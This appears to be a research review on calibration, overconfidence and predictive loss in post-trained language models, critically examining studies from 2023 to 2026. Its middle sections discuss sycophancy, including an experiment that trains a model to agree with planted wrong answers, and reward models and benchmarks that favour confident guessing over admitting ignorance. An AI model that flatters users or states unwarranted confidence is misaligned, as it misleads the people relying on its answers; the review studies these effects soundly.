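A calibrated model earns 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. A model that always blames the disk earns 0.60, and no other set of probabilities does as well. Training for correctness alone therefore leads to a model with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6. If the technician instead paid the logarithm of the probability given to the correct diagnosis, the average would be

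0.6 log q₁ + 0.3 log q₂ + 0.1 log q₃

which is highest when the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

A KL penalty reduces the problem but does not remove it. The three answers have average rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tilted distribution follows from these as before.

| | Confidence in the disk answer | Share of answers that are right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
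| β = 1 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The calibration error here is the confidence in the disk answer minus 0.60, the true frequency of failing disks. It grows as the share of right answers grows. The model gives more right answers only because it gives the less likely diagnoses less often, not because it has learned anything new about laptops.

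The technician's reward sharpens the distribution because it is highest for the answer to which the model already gave the highest probability. If annotators reward correct answers and the model starts out calibrated, answers with higher initial probability also receive higher rewards on average, which may be why a single temperature worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues. But once the other answers have a probability of zero, changing the temperature cannot raise it.

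### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Developers use rewards like the technician's to train models on mathematics and code. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how this training affects calibration. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of solutions to each problem, scores each one as right or wrong, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

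Ma and colleagues tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each problem. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Ordinary ECE can fall during training because accuracy rises, so they also used a version that counts only predictions where confidence exceeds accuracy. By that measure, calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

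Most of the overconfidence was therefore there before this training began. Ma and colleagues report that every starting model they tested, all of which they call base models, had an ECE above 0.3 on another set of competition problems. This seems to conflict with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found. But Nakkiran and colleagues list Qwen3-8B, the model that Ma and colleagues trained, as the post-trained counterpart of Qwen3-8B-Base. It therefore isn't a base model in the sense used here, and its initial overconfidence may well come from earlier post-training.

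Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that this kind of reward leads to overconfidence. They state that, without a term rewarding variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on one correct solution. But a model that splits its probability among several correct solutions earns the same reward, so the proof shows only that one of the optimal models is certain of a single solution. Still, if all the correct solutions to a problem end in the same number, every optimal model is certain of that number.

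Such certainty is justified on the training problems, because the model's answers are right. Ma and colleagues argue that the certainty carries over to similar problems where it isn't justified. A small change to a problem hardly affects the model's probabilities, but it can change the correct answer.

They also show that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident. They assume that a model is on average more confident in its correct solutions than in its incorrect ones, so training that makes correct solutions more likely also raises its overall confidence, which is already too high. By the same derivation, the two aims align when a model is underconfident. This could explain why post-trained Qwen3 models had lower errors than their base models on step-by-step answers, although their post-training involved more than this kind of reward.

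### Confidence in probabilities and in words

According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model can express confidence in at least three ways: through its token probabilities, by stating a confidence such as "I am 80% sure", and by hedging or declining to answer. The three can differ. Suppose the disk is at fault in 60% of cases and a model always answers "disk". Its token probabilities give that answer a confidence of 1, but if it added each time that it was 60% sure, its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

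Most of the evidence here concerns token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues used the probabilities of answer letters, and *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* used the probabilities of answer options. Nakkiran and colleagues counted sampled answers, which also depend on token probabilities. They did not study stated confidence.

The figures from Ma and colleagues are harder to classify. They define token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response. For a 500-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require a typical token probability of about 0.9997. The rise from 0.88 to 0.98 is therefore probably in some other measure, perhaps confidence stated in words.

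Preference fine-tuning can make a model's words overconfident without changing the probabilities of its answers. If people or a reward model prefer replies that sound certain, training makes such replies more likely, whatever answer they give. Researchers have found that reward models favour responses with high stated confidence, whatever their quality, and that models overstate their confidence more after RLHF than before. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models is sometimes better calibrated than their raw probabilities. Their *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a bias toward particular answers, in which these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

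Benchmarks may also encourage models to express too much confidence in words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense repeat an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score of zero as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, so developers who train models for high scores reward guessing.

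It is hard to check how far this applies to the most widely used models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they allow that they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI did publish a calibration comparison for GPT-4 in 2023.

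## Excess confidence in favoured answers, 2023 to 2026

A high calibration error doesn't show which answers a model overrates. The model could be overrating the answers it already found most likely, the answers its training rewarded, or outcomes that would be good. Only the last is optimism. There is plenty of evidence that post-trained models are overconfident in general, but much less that they are optimistic.

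### Three kinds of excess confidence

Suppose two patients, Maria and Omar, each ask a model whether a lump is harmless. Given their symptoms, the true chance that it is harmless is 70% for Maria and 30% for Omar. The table shows how three distortions would change the model's answers. General overconfidence sharpens the probabilities by raising them to the power 2.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1. The other two distortions multiply the odds of one answer by 2.72, as a reward of 1 would at β = 1. One favours "not harmless" because annotators rewarded warnings for sounding responsible, and the other favours "harmless" because the model overrates good outcomes.

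| Probability that the lump is harmless | Maria | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| General overconfidence | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Overconfidence in rewarded warnings | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Optimism | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Maria's case alone can't distinguish general overconfidence from optimism, because the good outcome is also the likely one. A test of optimism needs some questions on which the bad outcome is more likely, along with the real outcomes, to show whether the average forecast is too high. A test for overconfidence in rewarded answers has to compare the tuned model with its reference model on answers that training rewarded and on answers it didn't.

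Rewarded answers and good outcomes often coincide. In the laptop example, annotators liked the programs answer because it meant a cheap repair. Researchers can separate the two by asking for forecasts in a form that training didn't reward, such as a bare percentage. If a model trained to give reassuring replies also gives good outcomes higher percentages, the preference has affected its forecasts as well as its replies. Optimism can also arise without annotators. In the gamble example, it came from conditioning on success.

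### Confidence in a model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. The experimenters tested six open-weight post-trained models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They presented each of the four options in turn, either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and measured the model's confidence that the option was correct.

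Every model was more confident when the answer appeared to be its own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the experimenters measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and still between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

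The paper suggests that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model mistakes its own action for evidence. The experimenters put all four options into the assistant's part of the conversation, so an option's presence there carried no information about whether it was correct.

This bias raises confidence in right and wrong options alike, so it isn't a preference for particular answers. Because the experimenters looked for it only in post-trained models, the result can't show that preference fine-tuning caused it. They did compare base and post-trained models on ordinary calibration, and found that post-training raised ECE by an average of 13 points even without the chat format. Using the format added about 3 more.

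### Reward models that favour confident wording

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confident wording for its own sake. They compared two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. When a worse response had the high score and a better one had the low score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

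The effect on trained models is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO training worsens calibration, but in their results for Llama3-8B, ECE is lower after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons. ECE fell mostly because accuracy improved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 55% to 74%, and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. This sum rose from 0.985 to 0.996 on GSM8K, and by between 0.2 and 2.3 percentage points in the other eleven comparisons. PPO therefore probably made the model state only slightly higher confidence, and its confidence was often near the maximum already.

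Another of their comparisons changes only the reward model. Two versions of Llama3-8B were trained with PPO on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. One version used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a reward model retrained to favour high confidence scores on good responses and low ones on bad responses. On a test of common-sense questions answered directly, the ECE was 0.22 with the ordinary reward model and 0.12 with the retrained one, and accuracy was almost the same. The ECE before PPO was 0.21, so the retrained reward model improved calibration much more than the ordinary one harmed it.

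A preference for confident wording produces general overconfidence in words, not overconfidence in particular answers.

### Preference collapse

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes overconfidence to preference collapse, in which a tuned model favours one response over another more strongly than people do. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer response A to response B. If the model gives A more than 73% of the probability it assigns to the two, its preference has collapsed to some degree.

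The formula for the tilted distribution shows how this can happen. Under the standard model of annotators, a 73% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If the reference model finds A and B equally likely, the tuned model gives A a share of

1 / (1 + exp(−1/β))

This is 0.73 at β = 1, 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) had already described preference collapse as an extreme case of a bias that comes from the KL penalty.

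Avoiding preference collapse wouldn't necessarily make a model calibrated, because the 73% figure describes the annotators' preferences and could be far from the probability that A is true.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse also occurs on multiple-choice questions, where tuned models put too much probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. The preference-tuned models they tested had an expected calibration error of 14% to 20%. Further fine-tuning to restore calibration, which included training on questions with correct answers, reduced the error to between 2% and 7%.

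These figures are good evidence of general overconfidence, but weaker evidence that preference collapse caused it. Training on correct answers rewards accurate probabilities, so it could reduce overconfidence whatever its cause. A more informative test would be whether the models that most exaggerate annotators' preferences are also the most overconfident on exams.

### Sycophancy and planted wrong answers

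Sycophancy gives a more direct test of overconfidence in rewarded answers, because the favoured answer is whatever the user seems to believe. Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy in 2023, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite their work for the claim that RLHF can make models more sycophantic. But a model can repeat a user's mistake and still not assign it a higher probability when asked about it separately.

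In the later experiment on models' own answers, models were less confident in the user's answers than in their own. This is some evidence that agreement with users is not the strongest influence on confidence. It doesn't rule out sycophancy, since a user who mentions an answer may exert less pressure than one who insists on it.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic. The paper calls Qwen3-8B a base model, but it had already been post-trained. The training prompts contained planted wrong answers, and the model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with the planted answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. Sahoo trained a control version on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, then tested the original model and both trained versions on 1,000 MMLU questions.

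| | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 | 54.9% |

The sycophantic version's ECE was only 0.006 higher than the original model's. Sahoo acknowledges that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.38), but describes it as consistent evidence of worsening. The experiment doesn't establish the collapse named in the paper's title.

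Sahoo's study doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless to calibration either. Training may have been too weak, since it lasted only 750 steps and the original model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo cites a rise in loss from 0.00007 to 0.016 as evidence that training changed the model, but the rate at which the model agreed with wrong answers would be a more direct measure.

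The test also used ordinary exam questions, so it measured whether training on planted answers had caused general overconfidence. A test for overconfidence in the rewarded answers could put a wrong answer in the user's message and compare the probability the model gives that answer before and after training. If the probability rose only when the user seemed to believe the answer, ordinary ECE wouldn't detect the change.

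Sahoo also recalibrated all three versions, using a method that can change which answer is most likely. Afterwards, the sycophantic version's ECE was 0.042 and the control's was 0.037. Sahoo treats the gap as possible lasting damage, but the original model did worse than both, at 0.060.

### Tests of optimism

One test for optimism in language models comes from research on people, who often expect better luck for themselves than for others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) asks a model how likely a situation is for an unspecified person and then for the model itself. It treats higher estimates of good situations and lower estimates of bad ones for the model itself as signs of optimism. But the difference may be accurate, since a language model is less likely than a person to catch a cold.

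*Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether values influence the examples GPT-4 gives. The study asked the model for the average amount of something, such as hours of television a day, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, that last number was on the ideal side of the average (p = 0.033).

This is hard to interpret because the first number averaged between 2 and 6 in 32 of the 36 categories, including 3.7 calories a day and 3.2 hours of sleep a night. GPT-4 may just have tended to name small numbers, which would count as a bias toward the ideal whenever the average was large and the ideal was zero.

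Sivaprasad and colleagues also invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 the weekly hours that 100 people spent on it, with a grade for each. When asked for the first number that came to mind, GPT-4 again gave numbers shifted toward the ideal, but its estimates of the average stayed close to the true average. This suggests that values can affect the examples a model gives without changing its estimates. The experiment doesn't show whether preference fine-tuning was responsible, because it didn't include a base model. The section on human decisions covers whether models expect people to behave as they should.

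Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, did compare base and tuned models. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student doesn't pass. They combined the two percentages into a score called Skew:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

They interpret a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. By this measure, 14 of 16 commercial and open-weight models were optimistic.

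But swapping the two probabilities leaves Skew unchanged, so it can't show which outcome a model favours. The paper's opening example is a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its Skew is −15, which counts as pessimism, and would be the same if the two were swapped. Skew measures whether a model's probabilities for opposite outcomes add up to more or less than 100%. The ratings of the four exam options had a similar problem.

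Cho and Koshiyama report the two average percentages separately for six models and acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both. The last column of this table shows the difference between the two percentages.

| | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
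| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Only two of the six models give success a higher probability than failure. Skew classes Gemini Pro 3.1 as optimistic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as pessimistic, but Gemini favours failure more strongly. Even the last column can't show whether a model is too optimistic or too pessimistic, because the fictional scenarios have no real outcomes.

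The same problem affects the comparison of eleven pairs of base and chat models. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41. It also rose by 54 points in a Gemma pair and fell by 3 in a Mistral pair, although only 11% of the Mistral base model's answers were usable. Post-training changed how these models answer such questions, but whether skew rose or fell depended on the model family. The chat model's probabilities were more consistent than the base model's in five pairs and less consistent in six.

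None of these tests separates optimism from other biases. Comparing the eleven pairs could still reveal a change in optimism, because the base and chat models answered the same questions. Suppose a base model assigns 55% to success and 50% to failure, while its chat version assigns 65% and 60%. Skew rises from 5 to 25, but the difference between success and failure stays at 5 points, so the chat model is no more optimistic. If the chat version instead assigned 65% to success and 40% to failure, Skew would stay at 5 while the difference grew to 25 points. The paper reports only Skew for the pairs, but Cho and Koshiyama say they have released all the responses, so other researchers could calculate the difference.

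## Post-trained models as worse predictors of text, from 2024

When researchers test a post-trained model on its original task of predicting text, it usually does worse than its base model. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models lose some of their ability to predict as they learn to act, and that no agent can fully avoid this. There is good evidence that the loss occurs, but much weaker support for the claim that it is unavoidable.

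### Perplexity

The usual measure of text prediction is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of a model's average surprise in bits, so lower is better. A model that averages 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, as if it had to guess among eight equally likely tokens. Some researchers average over tokens and others over words, so figures from different papers aren't always comparable.

Suppose people on a forum open their replies with "Thanks" 40% of the time, "Hi" 30%, "Well" 20% and "No" 10%. A base model's probabilities match these frequencies exactly. Post-training then raises the probability of "Thanks" to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each.

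| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on its own openings | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Perplexity on people's openings | 3.6 | 16.0 |

For a well-trained base model, the two figures should be about equal, for much the same reason that base models tend to be calibrated. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that at the end of pretraining, the average entropy of predictions from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of base models, matches their average surprise on real text.

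### Nine collections of text

Li and colleagues compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained by RLHF. They used nine collections of text:

- Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, which are common in pretraining data
- BBC news stories and scientific papers that appeared after the models were built
- a set of instructions with responses
- three sets of conversations with assistants, two of them from Anthropic

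The RLHF models consistently had higher perplexity, even on the conversations. This is not very surprising, because RLHF rewards the replies that annotators like best, whereas a collection of conversations also contains users' messages and mediocre replies.

The experimenters then trained both kinds of model further on text from the same collections. The RLHF models improved but still predicted it less well than the base models. So the loss isn't trivial to reverse, but the result doesn't show whether it was permanent or whether more training would have eliminated it.

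Another test checked whether the RLHF models still ranked the possible next tokens correctly. If they did, rescaling their probabilities by changing the temperature might repair the damage, but it couldn't correct a wrong ranking. In the Shannon Game, a model guesses the last word of a story passage, starting with its most probable candidate, until it is right. The average number of wrong guesses rose from 7.6 for the base Llama 2 7B to 10.0 for its RLHF version, and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70B models.

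### Predictable to themselves

The RLHF models were much better at predicting their own text. When they continued it, their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human text, by contrast, the RLHF models gave a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models.

Li and colleagues also looked for repeated phrases in 100 responses from each model to each of 80 prompts. They chose sampling settings that made short phrases about equally varied in both kinds of model. On average, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in 60% of the RLHF models' responses. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, an RLHF model repeated several long phrases in the same order in nearly every response. Li and colleagues call these phrases anchor spans and compare them to an outline, with freer text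 in between.

Li and colleagues' explanation starts with the risk that a long response will go wrong. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing a response, about 39% of 500-token responses will go wrong. A model can reduce this risk by steering toward phrases it can reliably continue, and it can plan further ahead if it knows roughly what it will write later. Training for reward therefore favours predictable responses. But a good predictor of human writing has to preserve the uncertainty about what people will write. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed capacity must trade off earning reward against predicting human writing.

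### Later models

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, found a similar loss on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other documents. Perplexity per word was 9.9 for Llama 2 7B and 13.9 for its chat version, and 9.8 for OLMo 2 7B and 12.8 for its DPO version. In bits, these losses are two to three times the gain from using a 13B base model instead of a 7B one. Despite their higher overall perplexity, the chat models predicted some kinds of text better than the base models did, particularly in dialogue.

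*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports the pattern in the forum example. Post-trained models had very low perplexity on their own dialogue and much higher perplexity on human dialogue, while base models had nearly the same perplexity on both.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) covers 22 combinations of model family and text collection. In 18 to 20 of them, depending on the measure, instruction tuning widened the gap between the model's surprise at human writing and at its own. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, where the gap hardly changed.

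### Does acting have to harm prediction?

The claim that any agent must predict text worse goes further than the argument supports. A model's probabilities depend on the context, so one model could give "Thanks" a probability of 0.97 when writing its own reply and 0.40 when predicting a stranger's. Writing replies and predicting text conflict only if the context doesn't show whose text comes next. Li and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that prompts rarely specify everything a user wants. But that is a practical difficulty that clearer labels for each speaker might reduce.

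They also argue mathematically that an agent free to choose its next state does at least as well as one whose actions have random results. This is true, but it shows only that control is useful. An agent could fully control its own words and still predict other people's accurately.

One of their own experiments suggests that prediction can include a good deal of acting. They trained simple classifiers to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal activations. The base model's activations were more informative about the RLHF model's text than the RLHF model's activations were about the base model's text.

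If limited capacity caused the loss, larger models should lose less, but the evidence is mixed. In the Shannon Game, RLHF added about 2.4 wrong guesses at 7B and 2.5 at 70B, although it lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 12 percentage points at 7B and only 1 at 70B. In the creative writing study, the gap for *New Yorker* stories grew from 2.18 to 3.02 in OLMo 2 7B but only from 2.15 to 2.32 in the 32B model.

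The experiments also don't establish that self-predictability causes the loss. They compare finished models that show both, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and lacked the resources to repeat the training with different random seeds. Testing whether one causes the other would require changing how predictable a model's responses are without changing the rest of its training.

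### Reading times

People read less predictable words more slowly, so a word's surprisal (its negative log probability under a language model) can help predict how long they take to read it. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) tested 26 models on two sets of reading times. It measured how much adding surprisal improved predictions based on each word's length and frequency, and also tested the entropy of the models' predictions.

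Post-training made GPT-3.5 worse at predicting reading times and made Falcon, which had only supervised fine-tuning, somewhat better. Kuribayashi and colleagues say that Llama 2 tended to get worse, but this is mostly true of its entropy, which predicted reading times less well after tuning in ten of twelve comparisons. Its surprisal predicted them better after tuning in four of six. Tuning may therefore have damaged these models' estimates of their own uncertainty more than their ranking of easy and difficult words.

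A model that predicts text better doesn't necessarily predict human reading times better. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) reports that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and less well with further training. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) attributes this to readers' sensitivity to simple statistics of short word sequences, which large models move beyond.

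Post-trained models could thus have fit reading times better because they predict text worse. Kuribayashi and colleagues allowed for this by fitting a trend line to the base models. In 32 of 34 comparisons, post-trained models fit reading times less well than the line predicted for their perplexity. So the errors that post-training introduces seem to differ from those that make weaker base models resemble readers. Binz, Akata and colleagues also found some of the largest losses in human-likeness in experiments on language, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026).

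### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks need a spread of answers instead of a single best one. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 7. Post-training strengthened that preference, and Meta's own post-trained version chose 7 most of the time.

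When asked for ten random numbers in a row, every post-trained version most often produced a list with no repeats. Truly random lists most often have three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The base models matched this random pattern.

West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors and a game of hiding in one of seven places. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always chose the best reply to its most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. Tulu is a post-training recipe whose developers published the model after each stage.

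| | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, complete | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

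DPO reduced performance more than supervised fine-tuning did in rock paper scissors, but less in the hiding game. Llama 3.1 8B also did much worse in both games after Meta's post-training, although it was one of the two exceptions in the creative writing study.

A poetry experiment hints at why annotators might encourage this. People judged short poems by the 70B models on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant, and the judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The sample was small, with only five poems per model and topic.

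None of these tasks shows that the models have lost information about how often things happen. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real-world distributions, and post-trained models did as well as their base models or better. A model may describe a distribution correctly and still be unable to sample from it.

### Chat format, supervised fine-tuning or preferences

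Part of the narrowing comes from the chat format. According to *The Price of Format* (2025), the templates that mark conversational turns make post-trained models' responses less varied. Without the format, though, a post-trained model may not recognise that its task is to continue a document. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human texts to continue. Base models continued the texts, while post-trained models tended to summarise or evaluate them until a system prompt told the models to go on in the same style. This confusion can't be the whole explanation, since Kuribayashi and colleagues got consistent results after telling the models to predict the next word.

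Supervised fine-tuning is often the post-training stage that narrows a model's answers most. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measures how far a model's answers are from those of a large group of other models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the distance fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning. When asked to pick a word, the base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%, and the later stages reduced it to 2%.

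How much this stage narrows the range of a model's answers depends on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three post-trained versions of Olmo 3 7B and measured how much their answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

| Percentage of the base model's diversity | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
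|---|---|---|---|
| Think version | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct version | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93 |

The Think version learned from reasoning generated by only two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think version's supervised checkpoint, and further supervised training on broader data raised its diversity from 38% to 62%. DPO then removed much of the gain. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, so losing diversity isn't always harmful.

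A model that gives narrower answers may still predict other people's text just as well, and there is less evidence on how each training stage affects that prediction. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that perplexity rose by 14% to 34% in the Falcon models, which had only supervised fine-tuning, and by 35% to 101% in the Llama 2 models, which also had RLHF. A version of GPT-3.5 with supervised fine-tuning had lower perplexity than one with RLHF, 73 against 84 on one set of texts and 38 against 44 on the other. These results suggest that RLHF makes prediction worse still, but the models also differ in other ways.

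*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing OLMo 3 32B after each training stage. It measures the entropy of the model's predictions as it reads its own text and text by other models. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more certain about its own text than about other models' text only when the text appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation. After DPO, this was also true when the text appeared in the user's part or without any chat format, and reinforcement learning slightly widened the difference. Because the comparison is with text by other models, it doesn't show that people's writing became harder to predict at the same stage.

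## Base and post-trained models as predictors of human decisions, 2025 and 2026

Post-training also tends to make models worse at predicting what people do in experiments, especially when the prediction depends on what has already happened. But post-trained models predict some simple choices better than base models, and are often better at estimating how a whole population would answer a question.

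### Psych-201

In one psychology experiment, participants saw strings such as "bunkpunk" and "bloodshed" and pressed one key if the string was an English word and another if it wasn't. One participant answered that "seaplane" wasn't a word. A model that gives the right answer will mispredict this response, so a model that predicts people well has to assign some probability to mistakes.

Binz and colleagues compiled Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and did in a session. A model therefore predicts each response given the person's earlier responses, and its score is the average surprise, or negative log probability, of the actual responses.

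Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted human decisions better than its post-trained version in almost every pair. Binz and colleagues express this gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with further training on images.

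These effects are small, since even a d of 0.2 is small by the usual convention. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time. The result is convincing because it is consistent across model families, sizes and kinds of training. Using the tuned models' usual chat format made their predictions worse, so the lack of that format doesn't explain why they predicted less well than the base models.

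The gap between base and chat models has grown in newer generations. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same generations, so the gap may have grown because the chat models improved less rather than because they got worse.

### More than sharpening

A simple explanation would be that post-training makes models too certain. Suppose 60% of participants choose the first of two options. A model that gives that option a probability of 0.6 has an average surprise of 0.97 bits, while one that gives it 0.9 averages 1.42 bits. Both models assign the first option the higher probability, so both predict the choices of 60% of participants correctly. If post-training only sharpened the probabilities, it would increase surprise without reducing accuracy.

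Binz and colleagues tested this on the experiments in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. The post-trained models were less accurate too, so sharpening can't be the only cause. Post-training must also have changed which response had the highest probability in some models.

The losses were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This explanation fits the "seaplane" example, but the researchers didn't test it by varying the training.

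They also gave the models details about each participant, including age, education and any clinical diagnosis. This hardly changed either kind of model's predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Labelling the speaker more clearly therefore doesn't seem to be enough to keep prediction separate from acting, at least when the model already has that person's earlier responses.

### Games with a history

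Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game:

- bargaining over how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round
- 20 rounds of deciding whether to buy a product from a seller who may be lying about its quality
- negotiating a price
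- ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, or of a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different options

At each decision, the experimenters took each model's probabilities for the possible moves and rescaled them to sum to 1. If "accept" had a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the model's forecast of acceptance was 0.6. They then correlated the forecasts with what people did, and the model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor. They excluded pairs of models in which neither reached a correlation of 0.3, or in which either put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted moves.

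| | Base model wins | Post-trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-player games | 14 | 57 |
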